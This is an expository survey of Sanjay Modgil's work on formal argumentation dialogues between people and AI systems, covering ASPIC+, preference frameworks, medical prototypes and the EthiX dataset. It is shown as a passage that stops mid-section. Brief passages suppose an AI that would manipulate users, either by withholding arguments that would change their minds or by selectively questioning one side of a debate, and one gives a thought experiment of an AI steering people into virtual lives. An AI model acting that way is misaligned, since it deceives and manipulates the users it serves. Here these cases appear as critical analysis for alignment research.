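# Sanjay Modgil on argumentation-based dialogue between humans and AI systems

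## Modgil's case for reasoning through dialogue

Argumentation-based dialogue is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how two or more parties, human or machine, can reach a conclusion by exchanging arguments under explicit rules. Researchers specify what counts as an argument or an objection to one, which replies a speaker may make, and how to work out who is ahead at any point.

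Sanjay Modgil is a Reader (a senior British academic rank below professor) in Artificial Intelligence at King's College London, according to the university's profile page *Sanjay Modgil*. On his own web page, *Sanjay Modgil*, he also lists a visiting professorship in philosophy at the University of Milan and says his long-term aim is to ensure that future AI systems make decisions in line with human values and preferences. He argued in a 2017 position paper that dialogue is a way to achieve this, and revised the proposal with two colleagues in 2024. Both papers rely on a few ideas from logic.

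### Arguments, attacks and dialogues

In everyday reasoning, new information can make us withdraw an earlier conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, in contrast to classical logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Brewka, Dix and Konolige give the standard example in *A Tutorial on Nonmonotonic Reasoning*: if all we know about Tweety is that he is a bird, we conclude that he can fly, but we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that he is a penguin.

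One way to model the withdrawal is as a dispute between arguments. An argument consists of premises linked by rules of inference to a conclusion, as in "Tweety is a bird, birds normally fly, so Tweety flies" or "Tweety is a penguin, penguins do not fly, so Tweety does not fly." One argument attacks another when it contradicts a premise, an inference step or the conclusion of the other. The two Tweety arguments attack each other, so they are tied until someone gives a reason to prefer one. Here the reason is that the information about penguins is more specific. An attack that succeeds given such preferences is called a defeat, so the penguin argument defeats the bird argument but not the reverse.

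Whether an argument is justified depends on the other arguments available. Under the approach that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, a set of arguments defends one of its members if it attacks every argument that attacks that member. A defeated argument can therefore become justified again when a new argument defeats its attacker. For example, an argument that someone misread a label as "penguin" would defeat the penguin argument, and the bird argument would again be justified.

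A lone reasoner starts with a fixed stock of beliefs, whereas in a dialogue the stock grows as people talk. A speaker's assertions go into a commitment store, the public record of the premises and rules that bind the speaker, and the other side may build arguments from it. Speakers can also make a bare claim, ask "why?", concede or retract. Asking "why?" counts as an attack, because whoever made the claim carries the burden of proof. Statements are scored backward from the end of the conversation. A statement is winning if nobody has attacked it or if all the attacks on it are losing, and it is losing otherwise. A claim is therefore losing while a "why?" goes unanswered, and a good answer makes it winning again.

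To guide what a speaker says next, Modgil borrows argument schemes, which are templates for common patterns of argument collected by philosophers, especially Douglas Walton. He most often uses a scheme for action: in circumstances S, doing A will have effect E, which achieves goal G and so promotes value V. Each scheme has critical questions, the standard challenges to arguments of its type. A speaker can ask "Is S true?" to request evidence about the circumstances, or "Does A have an undesirable side effect?" to prompt a counter-argument against doing A. Schemes give people and programs a common format because a person can fill in the template in English and a program can fill it in with symbols.

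People rarely fill in a complete argument template when they speak. An argument with a premise or conclusion left unstated is called an enthymeme. In Modgil's example, Paul argues that the press should not publish certain information about Tony Blair's private life, because Blair is no longer a public figure and the information is not in the public interest. Trevor replies, "but Blair is UN envoy for the Middle East". Although the "but" signals an attack, Trevor has left out the rule that would connect Blair's job to Paul's argument. He might be disputing either premise or the conclusion. A well-designed system would prompt Paul to ask Trevor which one he means.

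Dialogues also differ in their purpose. In a persuasion dialogue, one side tries to convince the other of a claim, while in an inquiry dialogue the speakers work together to find the right answer or decision. This difference matters in the 2024 paper.

### The argument about people

In his 2017 position paper, *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, Modgil borrows the teaching term "scaffolding" for support that improves the quality and widens the scope of someone's reasoning. He argues that structured dialogue can let people and AI systems support each other's reasoning in this way.

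Modgil's argument that dialogue software should improve human reasoning has three premises. The first is that people who reason alone make systematic errors. The second is that they reason better when they argue with others who also want the right answer. The third is that formal models of dialogue can be turned into software that supports and extends this kind of arguing.

The first two premises come from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They start from the problem that listeners gain a great deal from what others tell them, but dishonest speakers can exploit them. Listeners therefore need what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance, which means judging how far to trust the source and checking whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker whom the listener does not simply trust can instead start from premises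 the listener accepts and show that the conclusion follows. On this theory, reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating such arguments, and private reflection is a side use.

The theory explains confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence on one's own side, as useful to someone who is trying to convince others. Mercier and Sperber expect much less of it in people who are judging arguments than in people who are producing them, since a listener who only wants to be well informed gains by telling good arguments from bad. The bias causes trouble when nobody judges the arguments. A person reasoning alone collects reasons for a view they already hold, and so does a group of like-minded people. Among people who disagree but share "a common interest in the truth", the bias leads to a division of labor, in which each person searches for the best case for one answer and the others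 test it. On some logic puzzles, groups do far better than individuals.

In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, a reply to Mercier and Sperber, Evans (2011) grants that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that it then came to support reflective thinking and decisions with serious consequences. If he is right, solitary thought is less of a misuse of reasoning than their theory implies. This need not undermine Modgil's case, which depends on the observed gap between reasoning alone and reasoning together. That gap could be real whatever its evolutionary history.

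Two other weak points matter more. Much of the clearest evidence comes from puzzles with a provable answer, but Modgil wants to apply the lesson to medicine, politics and ethics. Where no proof is available, Mercier and Sperber say only that good arguments should be expected to win, which is not always enough for truth to win. Mercier and Landemore (2012), in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, extend the theory to political deliberation and acknowledge that this assumes political questions have better and worse answers. Someone who denies this about ethics has little reason to agree with Modgil that the lesson from logic puzzles applies to values.

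The other weak point is the third premise. The psychological evidence comes from people arguing with people, so it doesn't directly show whether software can produce the same benefit. Mercier and Landemore also set a demanding standard for deliberation. They don't count a listener as deliberating if the listener uses the other side's arguments only to come up with rebuttals, because those arguments never had a chance to change the listener's mind. A program that scores replies can detect an unanswered objection much more easily than an objection that someone answered without considering it.

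Modgil proposes three uses, in descending order of confidence, starting with education. Mercier and Sperber report that courses in critical thinking, which try to correct the bias one person at a time, have had weak results, and Modgil concludes that students should spend more time arguing with people who disagree with them. Software could show students who is winning, which statements they must answer to change that, and what arguments they could build from what has been said so far.

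Modgil's detailed example is E-Clinic, an imagined tool for medical students. He cites research suggesting that ward rounds are where junior doctors gain more than half of their skill in choosing between diagnoses and treatments. On these rounds, senior clinicians challenge their assumptions, suggest alternatives and put hypothetical cases to them. But clinicians are short of time, and the cases are limited to the conditions of the patients on the ward. E-Clinic would take the clinician's role and have access to medical databases. In 2017 it was an idea, and Modgil identified the obvious obstacle as computers' limited ability to understand ordinary language.

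Modgil's example for democratic deliberation is Parmenides, an existing prototype web application that sets out a policy proposal using the scheme for action and asks citizens whether they accept each assumption behind it. He would extend it with artificial participants that challenge citizens with evidence they have not seen.

The last and most speculative use is against echo chambers on social media, where filtering algorithms show people what they already believe. A program might search the web for the best arguments against a user's opinions and present them. Modgil asks whether a typical user would want this. The question is a serious one for his own premises, because Mercier and Sperber's optimism applies to people who disagree and want to get the answer right, and someone comfortable in an echo chamber may meet neither condition. Modgil answers that schooling might make exposure to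 counter-arguments feel normal, but that would take a generation.

### The argument about machines

The other half of the 2017 paper is about what people can do for AI. It addresses the value alignment problem, which Modgil takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. The problem is that a capable system may achieve its operator's goal in a way the operator would never have accepted. In Modgil's own example, someone instructs a future AI to maximize human happiness. The AI steers people into increasingly virtual lives for their own benefit, on the view that happiness is a matter of brain chemistry and that external circumstances affect it little. Whether and why that outcome is bad is a question about values.

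One proposed remedy is for machines to learn human values as they go. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns behavior that earns a given reward, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning it observes behavior and infers what reward would explain that behavior. To learn values this way, a system would watch people, ask them questions, and work out what they care about.

Modgil thinks this is not enough, because it depends on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that people's actions reveal their preferences, and their preferences reveal their values. But people often behave badly, and a machine that infers values from behavior risks learning the bad behavior too. The second is that people know enough to settle an ethical question when the machine asks. They often do not, especially when the question is about an unprecedented technology. Modgil's example is fertility treatment.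 The British government appointed the moral philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry into human fertilization and embryology, which led to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The committee had to work out an answer because most people had never had to form a view, so a machine could have observed the public for years before the inquiry without finding one.

Modgil proposes supplementing value learning with "value deliberation", in which people and AI systems exchange arguments about what to do in a hard case. The system contributes far more information and can look further ahead at consequences, while the people contribute their values, which they may revise in light of what they hear. He compares this process to how human societies gradually acquire norms. Many models of argument treat preferences and rankings of values as fixed inputs, but people who deliberate about values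 also dispute the rankings, so Modgil relies on his earlier work on arguments about preferences.

Deliberation and value learning overlap, because inverse reinforcement learning, as Russell and others propose to use it, already includes asking people questions. But in deliberation, the human and the AI can each challenge an answer, and a person who has no answer yet can arrive at one during the exchange.

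### What changed in 2024

By 2024 large language models had removed much of the obstacle to E-Clinic. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024), a research roadmap by Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli, Oana Cocarascu and Modgil, all at King's, makes language models the machine partner in the dialogue. It is also more favourable to value learning. Russell and his colleagues had by then developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system always remains uncertain about what people value and keeps learning through observation, questions and instruction. The roadmap treats dialogue as a way for the system to do this while it carries out its other tasks. People refine their positions in conversation, and the system learns from the refined positions.

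The larger change is from persuasion to inquiry. Most formal work on dialogue had modeled persuasion as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues consider that unsuitable for joint decisions. In a persuasion dialogue, each side builds its own arguments and is not supposed to attack them. In an inquiry, one speaker may supply a premise that another's argument lacks, and speakers should be free to attack their own arguments, because the aim is to test them. On this view, the AI should explore the space of ethical positions with the user, not try to persuade the user to adopt one.

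Under the roadmap, a system must choose its schemes and questions strategically, help speakers complete their enthymemes, and have schemes for ethical reasoning and for comparing ethical verdicts. It should also let speakers make moves such as exposing a contradiction, and change their beliefs as a result. The outcomes of the dialogue should provably match the underlying logic, even when the speakers argue about preferences.

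Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues expect this last requirement, the match, to hold if the participants are honest and make every relevant move the rules allow. They call this condition reasonable because the aim is collaborative. It may be reasonable for the human, but for the AI it assumes much of what alignment research is trying to secure, since a system with aims of its own could follow every rule of the dialogue and leave out the argument that would have changed the user's mind.

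The roadmap illustrates the method with a personal assistant, built on a language model, that is planning a user's holiday. The assistant offers a week at a beach resort in either Dubai or Miami, based on the user's budget and tastes in weather and landscape. The user prefers Miami, and when the assistant asks why, the user answers that, according to Amnesty International, Dubai has unethical labor practices. The assistant agrees to prepare an itinerary for Miami.

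In terms of arguments, it goes as follows. Call the case for Dubai A and the case for Miami B. Both fill in the scheme for action in the same way: given this budget and these tastes, going there achieves the goal of a holiday and promotes the value of pleasure. The user can take only one of the two trips, so A and B attack each other, and nothing so far decides between them. The user's bare preference tips the balance toward B, but the assistant's "why?" asks for a reason. The user then takes up one of the scheme's critical questions, whether the action harms some other value, and answers it with a new argument, C, which says that Dubai has unethical labor practices because an expert source reports them. C defeats A. Since A was the only argument against B, and nobody has challenged C, B is justified and the dialogue settles on Miami. (The printed analysis at one point has C defeating the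 case for Miami and credits the assistant with the user's lines. The dialogue itself makes clear that this is a slip.)

The assistant would have learned much less from watching the user book Miami. The choice could reflect a liking for Florida just as well as a concern about labor conditions, and the two lead to different advice about the next trip. Stating the reason as an argument also keeps it open to question. C is an argument from expert opinion, a scheme with its own critical questions, and a successful challenge to the source would make Dubai an option again.

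Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues then vary the example so that the user says only "Dubai has unethical labor practices" and names no source. This is an enthymeme, a claim without its support. It does not defeat the case for Dubai until someone supplies the evidence, so Miami is not yet established. The assistant can ask why the user believes the claim. But the user may believe it and have meant the remark as a query, hoping the assistant can find the evidence. In that case the finished argument belongs to both of them, which the usual rules for persuasion would not allow.

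The roadmap tries to show how an AI might test someone's values without promoting its own, using an invented conversation about abortion. The user wants abortion to be illegal because all humans have a right to life. The AI asks for her view on the death penalty, which she supports. When the AI points out that the two positions conflict, she amends her principle to exclude people who take the life of another. The AI's method is Socratic. It asserts nothing about either issue, and the user could equally have resolved the conflict by giving up her support for the death penalty.

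Even so, the AI chose which question to ask. Most people hold some inconsistent views, and an AI that looked for inconsistencies on only one side of a debate could shift opinion a long way without stating a position. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues require a strategy for choosing questions, but mainly to make the conversation useful, and they give no test for whether the choice is even-handed. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Toni and colleagues, 2026) faces the same issue. It also proposes combining language models with formal argumentation, to build agents that reason with people rather than for them and whose decisions people can contest and revise. Being able to contest a decision helps most when the user can tell which arguments the agent left out.

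## The formal models and what has been proved about them

Software that tells students or citizens who is ahead in a discussion needs an exact rule for determining which claims the arguments so far support. Modgil takes the basic rule from Dung and adds a way for speakers to argue about the preferences that decide between conflicting arguments. He and his co-authors have proved some, but not all, of the results this requires.

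### Dung's framework

A Dung framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It leaves out what the arguments are about. The aim is to find sets of arguments that someone could reasonably accept together. Such a set must have no internal conflicts and must defend each of its members. The set is complete if it also includes every argument it defends. A framework can have several complete sets, the smallest of which is the grounded set. A complete set that is not part of a larger complete set is a preferred set.

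In Modgil's running example, one speaker says that London will be dry today because CNN forecast sunshine (argument A), and another says that it will be wet because the BBC forecast rain (argument B). A and B attack each other, so each can defend itself, and {A} and {B} are both preferred sets. The empty set is also complete because both arguments are attacked, so the grounded set is empty. Someone who accepts only grounded conclusions has no view about the rain, while someone who reasons with preferred sets may take either side.

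Preferences can break the tie. Modgil notes that they may come from the reliability of a source, a legal principle that newer legislation takes priority, or a ranking of values. In each case, A defeats B only if A attacks B and B is not strictly preferred to A. Dung's method then uses defeats in place of attacks and is otherwise unchanged. If everyone ranks CNN's forecast above the BBC's, A defeats B but B does not defeat A, and {A} is both the grounded set and the only preferred set.

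### ASPIC+ and its critics

Dung's framework does not specify how to build arguments or identify attacks. Modgil and Henry Prakken, a computer scientist at Utrecht University, fill this gap with ASPIC+, which grew out of a European Union research project. To use ASPIC+, one supplies a logical language, premises, and strict and defeasible rules. Anyone who accepts the conditions of a strict rule, such as "all penguins are birds", must accept its conclusion. With a defeasible rule, such as "birds fly", one accepts the conclusion unless there is a good reason not to.

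An argument is then a tree of rules leading from premises to a conclusion, and opponents can attack it in three places. They can deny a premise, deny the conclusion of a defeasible rule, or object that a defeasible rule does not apply in this case. Someone who points out that CNN's forecast was for London, Ontario makes the last kind of objection, which logicians call an undercut. The forecast was real, and nobody has given a reason to expect rain, but the forecast does not support the conclusion. Undercuts succeed regardless of preferences, while the success of the other two kinds of attack usually depends on how the attacking argument ranks against the part it targets.

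The main theorems about ASPIC+ concern four "rationality postulates" that Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed in 2007. One is that anyone who accepts an argument should also accept the smaller arguments inside it. The other three are that the accepted conclusions should not contradict each other, that they should include everything that follows from them by strict rules, and that those consequences should not contradict each other either. In *Revisiting Preferences and Argumentation* (2011), Modgil and Prakken extended ASPIC+ to arguments in classical logic and showed that the postulates still hold.

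Amgoud, who had worked on the original European project, objected in *Five Weaknesses of ASPIC+* (2012) that, among other things, the framework's notion of consistency is too narrow and the framework can return undesirable results. In one of her examples, the premises are x, "if x then y", and not-y. They cannot all be true in classical logic, but ASPIC+ counts them as consistent.

Prakken and Modgil, in *Clarifying some misconceptions on the ASPIC+ framework*, replied that her example contains no inference rules. Without rules, nothing connects "if x then y" to y, so the three premises are unrelated. When they added all the valid inferences of propositional logic as strict rules, the conflict appeared. The example then has three preferred sets, each containing only two of the premises, and a grounded set containing none of them. They also proved that, with these rules, consistency in ASPIC+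 is equivalent to classical consistency.

This answers the charge that the theorems are false, but it is less reassuring for someone building a dialogue system. Prakken and Modgil stress that ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying systems, so a badly behaved system built in it does not count against the framework. The theorems hold only under certain conditions, and whoever chooses the rules has to check that those conditions are met.

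Another of Amgoud's examples concerns ASPIC+'s ban on directly attacking the conclusion of a strict rule. Because of this ban, an argument with three defeasible steps and a strict last step can attack an argument whose only defeasible step comes last, and the second argument cannot attack back. Amgoud found this counter-intuitive, since the first argument has more steps that could fail. Prakken and Modgil answered that the example breaks one of their conditions, which requires that if r strictly implies x, then not-x strictly implies not-r. With this reversed rule added, the second argument can attack the first at an earlier step.

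In *Preferences and Unrestricted Rebut*, Caminada, Oren and Modgil himself later argued for dropping the restriction and defined a variant, ASPIC-, that still satisfies the postulates. More recently, in *On Polymorphic Attacks in the ASPIC+ and ASPICR Formalisms*, Baroni, Cerutti and Giacomin worked on a revision that overcomes some limitations of ASPIC+ by letting a set of arguments attack jointly. Logicians are still adjusting the framework but treat it as a standard starting point.

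### Arguing about preferences

In basic ASPIC+, the ranking of arguments is a fixed input. That suits a single reasoner, or lawyers who accept the same rules of precedence, but not people who dispute the ranking itself. Running the model separately with each person's ranking would show only that they reach different conclusions, not the reasons they might give each other for changing a ranking.

Modgil's solution, from *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009), is the extended argumentation framework (EAF). An EAF has a second kind of attack, which runs from an argument to an attack between two other arguments. In the weather example, the first speaker adds that CNN is statistically more accurate than the BBC (C). C attacks B's attack on A, but is compatible with the BBC having forecast rain. The other speaker replies that the BBC is more trustworthy (D), and D attacks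 A's attack on B. Since the preferences in C and D are opposite, C and D also attack each other.

Whether an attack succeeds now depends on which preferences one accepts. Argument A defeats argument B relative to a set of arguments S if A attacks B and no argument in S attacks that attack. S must still defend its members against every defeat, and must also protect the counter-attacks it uses to do so from arguments that would cancel them.

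With only A, B, C and D, the result is a stand-off. {A, C} is a preferred set because C cancels B's attack on A and also attacks its own attacker, D. {B, D} is preferred for the same reason. The set {A} can no longer defend itself, as it could in Dung's framework, because D would cancel A's attack on B and nothing in the set attacks D. The grounded set is empty because every argument has an attacker and nobody has yet established a preference.

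The first speaker then adds that statistics are a more rigorous basis for comparison than instincts about trustworthiness (E). Nothing attacks E, so it enters the grounded set. E cancels D's attack on C, so C enters the set, and C cancels B's attack on A, so A enters too.

| Arguments put forward | Grounded set | Preferred sets |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | empty | {A} and {B} |
| A, B, C, D | empty | {A, C} and {B, D} |
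| A, B, C, D, E | {A, C, E} | {A, C, E} |

E settles the matter only because nobody disputes it. If the second speaker argued that trustworthiness is the better basis, there would be a new stand-off between that argument and E. EAFs therefore let people discuss their preferences but don't guarantee agreement. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues acknowledge this in their example conversation about abortion. The user says that the right to life takes precedence over the right to choose, and the AI asks why. They suppose that the two sides then find no way to resolve the conflict between rights, which they consider the typical outcome, and the conversation turns to the consequences of each policy.

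EAFs are more complicated than Dung's frameworks, but they need not be harder to trust. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon show how to rewrite EAFs that include arguments about values as ordinary Dung frameworks. They prove the translation sound and complete, meaning that it yields exactly the right justified arguments.

### The 2017 dialogue framework

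An EAF evaluates arguments that are already on the table. In *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences* (2017), Modgil sets out rules for putting them there. The dialogue is a persuasion dialogue between a proponent, who opens with an argument for some claim, and an opponent. They have four kinds of moves:

- "Argue" puts forward an argument. After the opening, it must attack an earlier argument, contradict a preference that the other side has stated, or answer a "why".
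- "Prefer" puts forward an argument that the target of an attack is stronger than the attacker, which cancels the attack. It has no effect on undercuts, since those succeed regardless of preferences.
- "Why" asks for support for a premise, unless the speaker has already conceded it.
- "Concede" accepts a premise or conclusion of the other side's argument. The speaker may still attack the statement later, for example after learning something new.

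Players can give several replies to one move and can return to earlier moves, so the conversation branches. They cannot reply to themselves or give the same reply to a move twice. In the weather dialogue, the speakers argue A and B. The first speaker states C, a preference, the second argues D against it, and the first states E, a preference for C over D.

The rules refer only to what the speakers have said, not to what they believe. If a speaker uses a premise and doesn't answer a "why" question about it, the premise is removed from that speaker's commitment store. In one of Modgil's examples, the proponent argues for a claim from premises b and c. The opponent asks "why b?" and the proponent supports b with d, so the proponent's store now contains c and d. The opponent asks "why d?" and d is removed, leaving only c. The proponent then supports b with a new premise, e. The opponent argues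 against b from a premise p, and the proponent uses p to support d. The proponent's store now contains c, e and the opponent's premise p.

A speaker can answer "why d?" simply by asserting d again, which restores d as a premise. To prevent endless loops, the questioner in Modgil's account of ideal play cannot ask the same question again in that line of the conversation. The questioner can still attack d, but only with an argument.

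Earlier models had difficulty with follow-up questions. In Prakken's 2005 model, which uses fixed preferences, a counter-argument has to defeat its target when a speaker puts it forward. Suppose someone objects to a picnic by saying "it will rain" and, when asked why, cites an aching knee. If an argument is only as strong as its weakest part, the objection has become weaker, and perhaps it should never have counted as a defeat. Prakken avoided the problem by assuming that further support never weakens an argument, which rules out judging arguments by their weakest part.

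Modgil does not need this assumption. A counter-argument only has to attack its target, and the other side can dispute its strength later, once its support is known. If someone states a preference and the opponent then extends the argument, the preference no longer counts, and the speaker has to state a new one against the longer version. This matters for arguments about values, where people often learn how strong a reason is only by asking what supports it.

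### Two definitions of winning

Modgil defines the winner in two ways. One, based on content, pools the premises and rules in both commitment stores, builds every argument they allow, and evaluates the resulting EAF. The proponent wins if the opening argument, with any further support the pool provides, belongs to the grounded set or to at least one preferred set, depending on the version of the game.

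The other definition scores each move by its replies, working backward from the end of the conversation as described in the previous section. The proponent wins if the opening move survives. For preferred sets, Modgil adds two conditions. The proponent's surviving moves must not conflict with each other, since otherwise someone could defend a claim in one branch with an argument that contradicts their defense in another. The opponent also must not repeat a failed attack within one line of the conversation, or two speakers with conflicting forecasts could repeat A and B forever.

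Scoring replies would be convenient for a program, but the score is trustworthy only if it matches the content. Prakken had proved that the two match for fixed preferences and grounded sets. Modgil conjectured that they also match for preferred sets when the speakers argue about preferences, provided the speakers make every relevant legal move. He left the proof to later work, and in 2024 Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues still listed soundness and completeness for such dialogues as yet to be shown. Without a proof, a program that scores replies could in principle declare a winner whom the arguments do not support.

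Even with a proof, a winning claim could be wrong. The result would be the same if both forecasts were invented and nobody challenged them. The result also depends on whether grounded or preferred sets are used. If the weather dialogue stops after D, the speaker who said "dry" wins under preferred sets but loses under the grounded set. Had the other speaker opened the conversation with "wet", that claim would also have won under preferred sets. A win under preferred sets shows that a position can be defended against every objection without contradiction, and in a dispute about values this may be true of several incompatible positions. The grounded set is stricter, but in such disputes it will often be empty.

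### Enthymemes and limited reasoners

The theorems that Modgil's group has announced since 2017 concern enthymemes. In *Enthymemes in Dialogues* (2020), Andreas Xydis, Christopher Hampson, Modgil and Elizabeth Black define moves for repairing misunderstandings, such as "so what?" and "what did you think I meant by that?", but prove nothing about the outcomes of these dialogues. In *Towards a Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Enthymemes* (2021), the same group shows that, under certain conditions, each move has the same status as the corresponding argument in a Dung framework.

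Xydis, Hampson and colleagues (2022), in *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings*, extend the idea with an example about a restaurant. Alice says she can eat out because she has found a job. Bob objects that she owes money, and Alice answers that she has made a deal with her creditors. Alice now seems to be winning, but her reply does not contradict anything Bob has said. He asks what she took him to mean and learns that she was thinking of her bills, whereas he meant that she has to pay Kate back today. Her deal with the creditors does not cover the debt to Kate, so Bob's objection stands and Alice's claim fails.

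Scoring the conversation before Bob's question would have given the wrong winner. Xydis and colleagues state that the scores are correct if the speakers are honest and make every available move, but they omit the technical details for lack of space. Xydis completed a doctoral thesis on the subject in December 2022, according to King's College London's *Past PhD students* page.

These results use standard ASPIC+, with fixed preferences. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues see combining them with the 2017 framework as a significant next objective. A realistic conversation about values would need both, since people leave premises unstated and also dispute each other's priorities. It would also need rules for inquiry. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note a lack of work on these, with a 2009 system by Black and Anthony Hunter as a notable exception, but that system uses a different logic.

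Classical-logic models of argument usually make another idealization, which is that the premises of each argument must be consistent. Checking this can take more computation than a person or program can carry out. D'Agostino and Modgil relax the requirement in papers from 2018 and 2021, the second of which deals with reasoners with limited resources. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues credit the two papers with a form of attack in which a speaker shows that the premises of the other side's argument contradict each other. This is close to the Socratic question about the death penalty in their abortion example. Nobody in that line of work has yet formalized how the person challenged should change their beliefs afterward.

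The 2022 result assumes that speakers are honest and that they make every available move, both in a narrow sense. Honesty means that speakers are truthful about what they meant and how they understood each other, and that they offer an objection only if it would defeat the argument they take the other side to be making. Making every available move means using every argument that speakers can build from what someone has already said. Few people would do this in practice, since it requires pursuing every possible objection. Software could point out moves that the speakers have missed, because everything needed to find them is in the record of the dialogue.

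An AI system could withhold facts that nobody has mentioned and still satisfy both assumptions, because the theorem compares the result only with what the speakers said. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues mention a more ambitious standard, which compares the result with everything the participants believe. To meet it, the speakers would have to disclose every belief that bears on the question, and no one can check that from the transcript alone.

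## Prototypes, datasets and tests with language models

Theorems about ideal speakers don't show whether anyone can build a dialogue system that real people can use. Modgil helped develop two such systems for medicine. Since 2022, he and his colleagues at King's have worked on recognizing what kind of argument someone has just made, which any system must be able to do if people are to argue with it in ordinary language.

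### Two medical systems

In *Deliberation dialogues for reasoning about safety critical actions*, Tolchinsky, Modgil and colleagues (2012) describe ProCLAIM, a model for deliberating about actions that could do serious harm. They applied it to organ transplants, where clinicians must decide whether a donor's organ is fit to use. A software mediator runs the discussion. It shows participants which moves they can make at each stage, rejects irrelevant arguments, and weighs the rest to assess whether the transplant should go ahead.

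Schemes and critical questions provide the moves for challenging an argument for using the organ and for answering each challenge. The mediator also draws on medical guidelines and past cases, according to *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025). It judges how strong the arguments are, then uses Dung's method to determine which ones win. The model became part of Carrel+, an information system for managing organ transplants in Spain.

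General schemes were too vague for this purpose. The question "Does the action have an undesirable side effect?" is reasonable for a transplant, but the clinician still has to think of the side effects unaided. A scheme specialized for medicine could include a much more useful question, such as whether a particular illness in the donor's history rules out this particular organ. But someone with medical knowledge has to write the specialized schemes, and each new field needs its own.

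ProCLAIM is evidence that argument schemes can structure a real clinical decision in software. Testing whether it improves that decision would require comparing which organs clinicians accept and reject with and without it, and tracking patients' outcomes.

The other system, CONSULT, which Kökciyan, Modgil and others described in 2021, helps patients with several illnesses manage their own treatment. According to Shaheen and colleagues' summary, CONSULT combines health records, data from sensors that monitor symptoms, the clinician's input and treatment guidelines, and uses argumentation to resolve conflicts among them. Patients can then discuss the recommendations in a dialogue based on three argument schemes and their critical questions. CONSULT generates its text from templates, so it largely avoids the language problem that hindered E-Clinic. Like ProCLAIM, it shows that such a system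 is feasible, but not that patients do better with it.

### A dataset of ethical arguments

Without templates, a system has to work out which scheme an argument fits before it can look up the critical questions. *Towards an Argument Scheme Classification for Ethical Reasoning* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2022) gives the example of an argument that all humans should go vegan because a vegan society would do the least harm to wildlife. This argument fits the scheme for action, and one of that scheme's critical questions is whether the action would have the stated consequences. A reply that transporting vegan food over thousands of miles also kills wildlife answers that question, so it counts as an attack on the original argument.

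Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil began labeling ethical debates by hand, with the stated aim of supporting dialogical scaffolding. *EthiX* (2024) presents their dataset of 686 arguments from 22 debates on Kialo, a moderated website where users post short arguments for and against a thesis and vote on their impact. The topics include abortion, euthanasia, compulsory vaccination and whether anyone should create artificial general intelligence.

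The annotator chose each label using a published decision key, a series of two-way questions that leads to a scheme. For example, one argument reads "Access to legal abortion improves the health and safety of pregnant people." The annotator first restores the missing conclusion, that pregnant people should have the right to choose abortion, and then answers the key's questions. The argument does not rely on somebody's opinion or character, its conclusion is about a course of action, it focuses on the outcome of that action, and the outcome is positive. Two more questions lead to the label "argument from positive consequences".

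Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues found 45 of Walton's roughly 60 schemes in the debates, but nearly half of those appeared fewer than ten times. They kept the eight most common: arguments from example (120), values (118), positive consequences (96), cause to effect (87), expert opinion (81), negative consequences (78), alternatives (56) and analogy (50). In a real conversation, a system would also encounter the schemes they left out, and probably many more personal attacks. These are rare in EthiX, most likely because Kialo directs attention to claims rather than the people making them.

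A second annotator, a PhD student trained in the method by one of the team, labeled three of the debates, about 13% of the arguments. Cohen's kappa for the two sets of labels was 0.523, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues call this moderate and typical of research on extracting arguments from text. The annotators disagreed most about the labels "cause to effect" and "alternatives".

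Some of the disagreement arises because an argument can be read in more than one way. One Kialo user argues against banning abortion by citing the war on drugs as proof that prohibition fails. This could be an argument from example, which draws a general lesson from one case, or an argument from analogy, which compares drugs with abortion. A model's answer that differs from the label in EthiX may therefore be another defensible reading, and this will limit what the scores mean even for more capable models.

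To set a baseline, the team trained six older language models on 70% of the data and tested them on 20%, using the rest to adjust the settings. They report macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly applied labels and gives every scheme equal weight. The best model, ERNIE, scored 0.63, the other five scored between 0.53 and 0.55, and random guessing scored 0.08. When the test debate was on a topic absent from the training data, ERNIE was still the best but averaged only 0.52. The lower figure is more relevant to a system for open-ended ethical discussion, which would face new topics all the time.

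The lesson from medicine about specialized schemes also applies here. Walton's schemes describe how people argue in general. The team is developing others from ethical theories such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics, to guide how people and AI systems should argue about ethics. One idea is to treat some personal attacks as legitimate challenges from virtue ethics, because defending an action purely by its consequences may reveal a character flaw.

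### Can language models recognize the schemes?

The models in the baseline needed training on labeled examples. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025) tested whether general-purpose models could do the task from instructions alone, comparing seven: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok-2, Mistral and Llama 3.2. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the results reflect what models could do then.

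Each model saw an argument and the topic of the debate, and had to pick a scheme from a list. The team merged the schemes for positive and negative consequences, which left seven. The team tried prompts with a plain instruction, an instruction to reason step by step, the formal definitions of the schemes, or informal descriptions that ChatGPT had written. They tested each prompt with and without two worked examples of each scheme.

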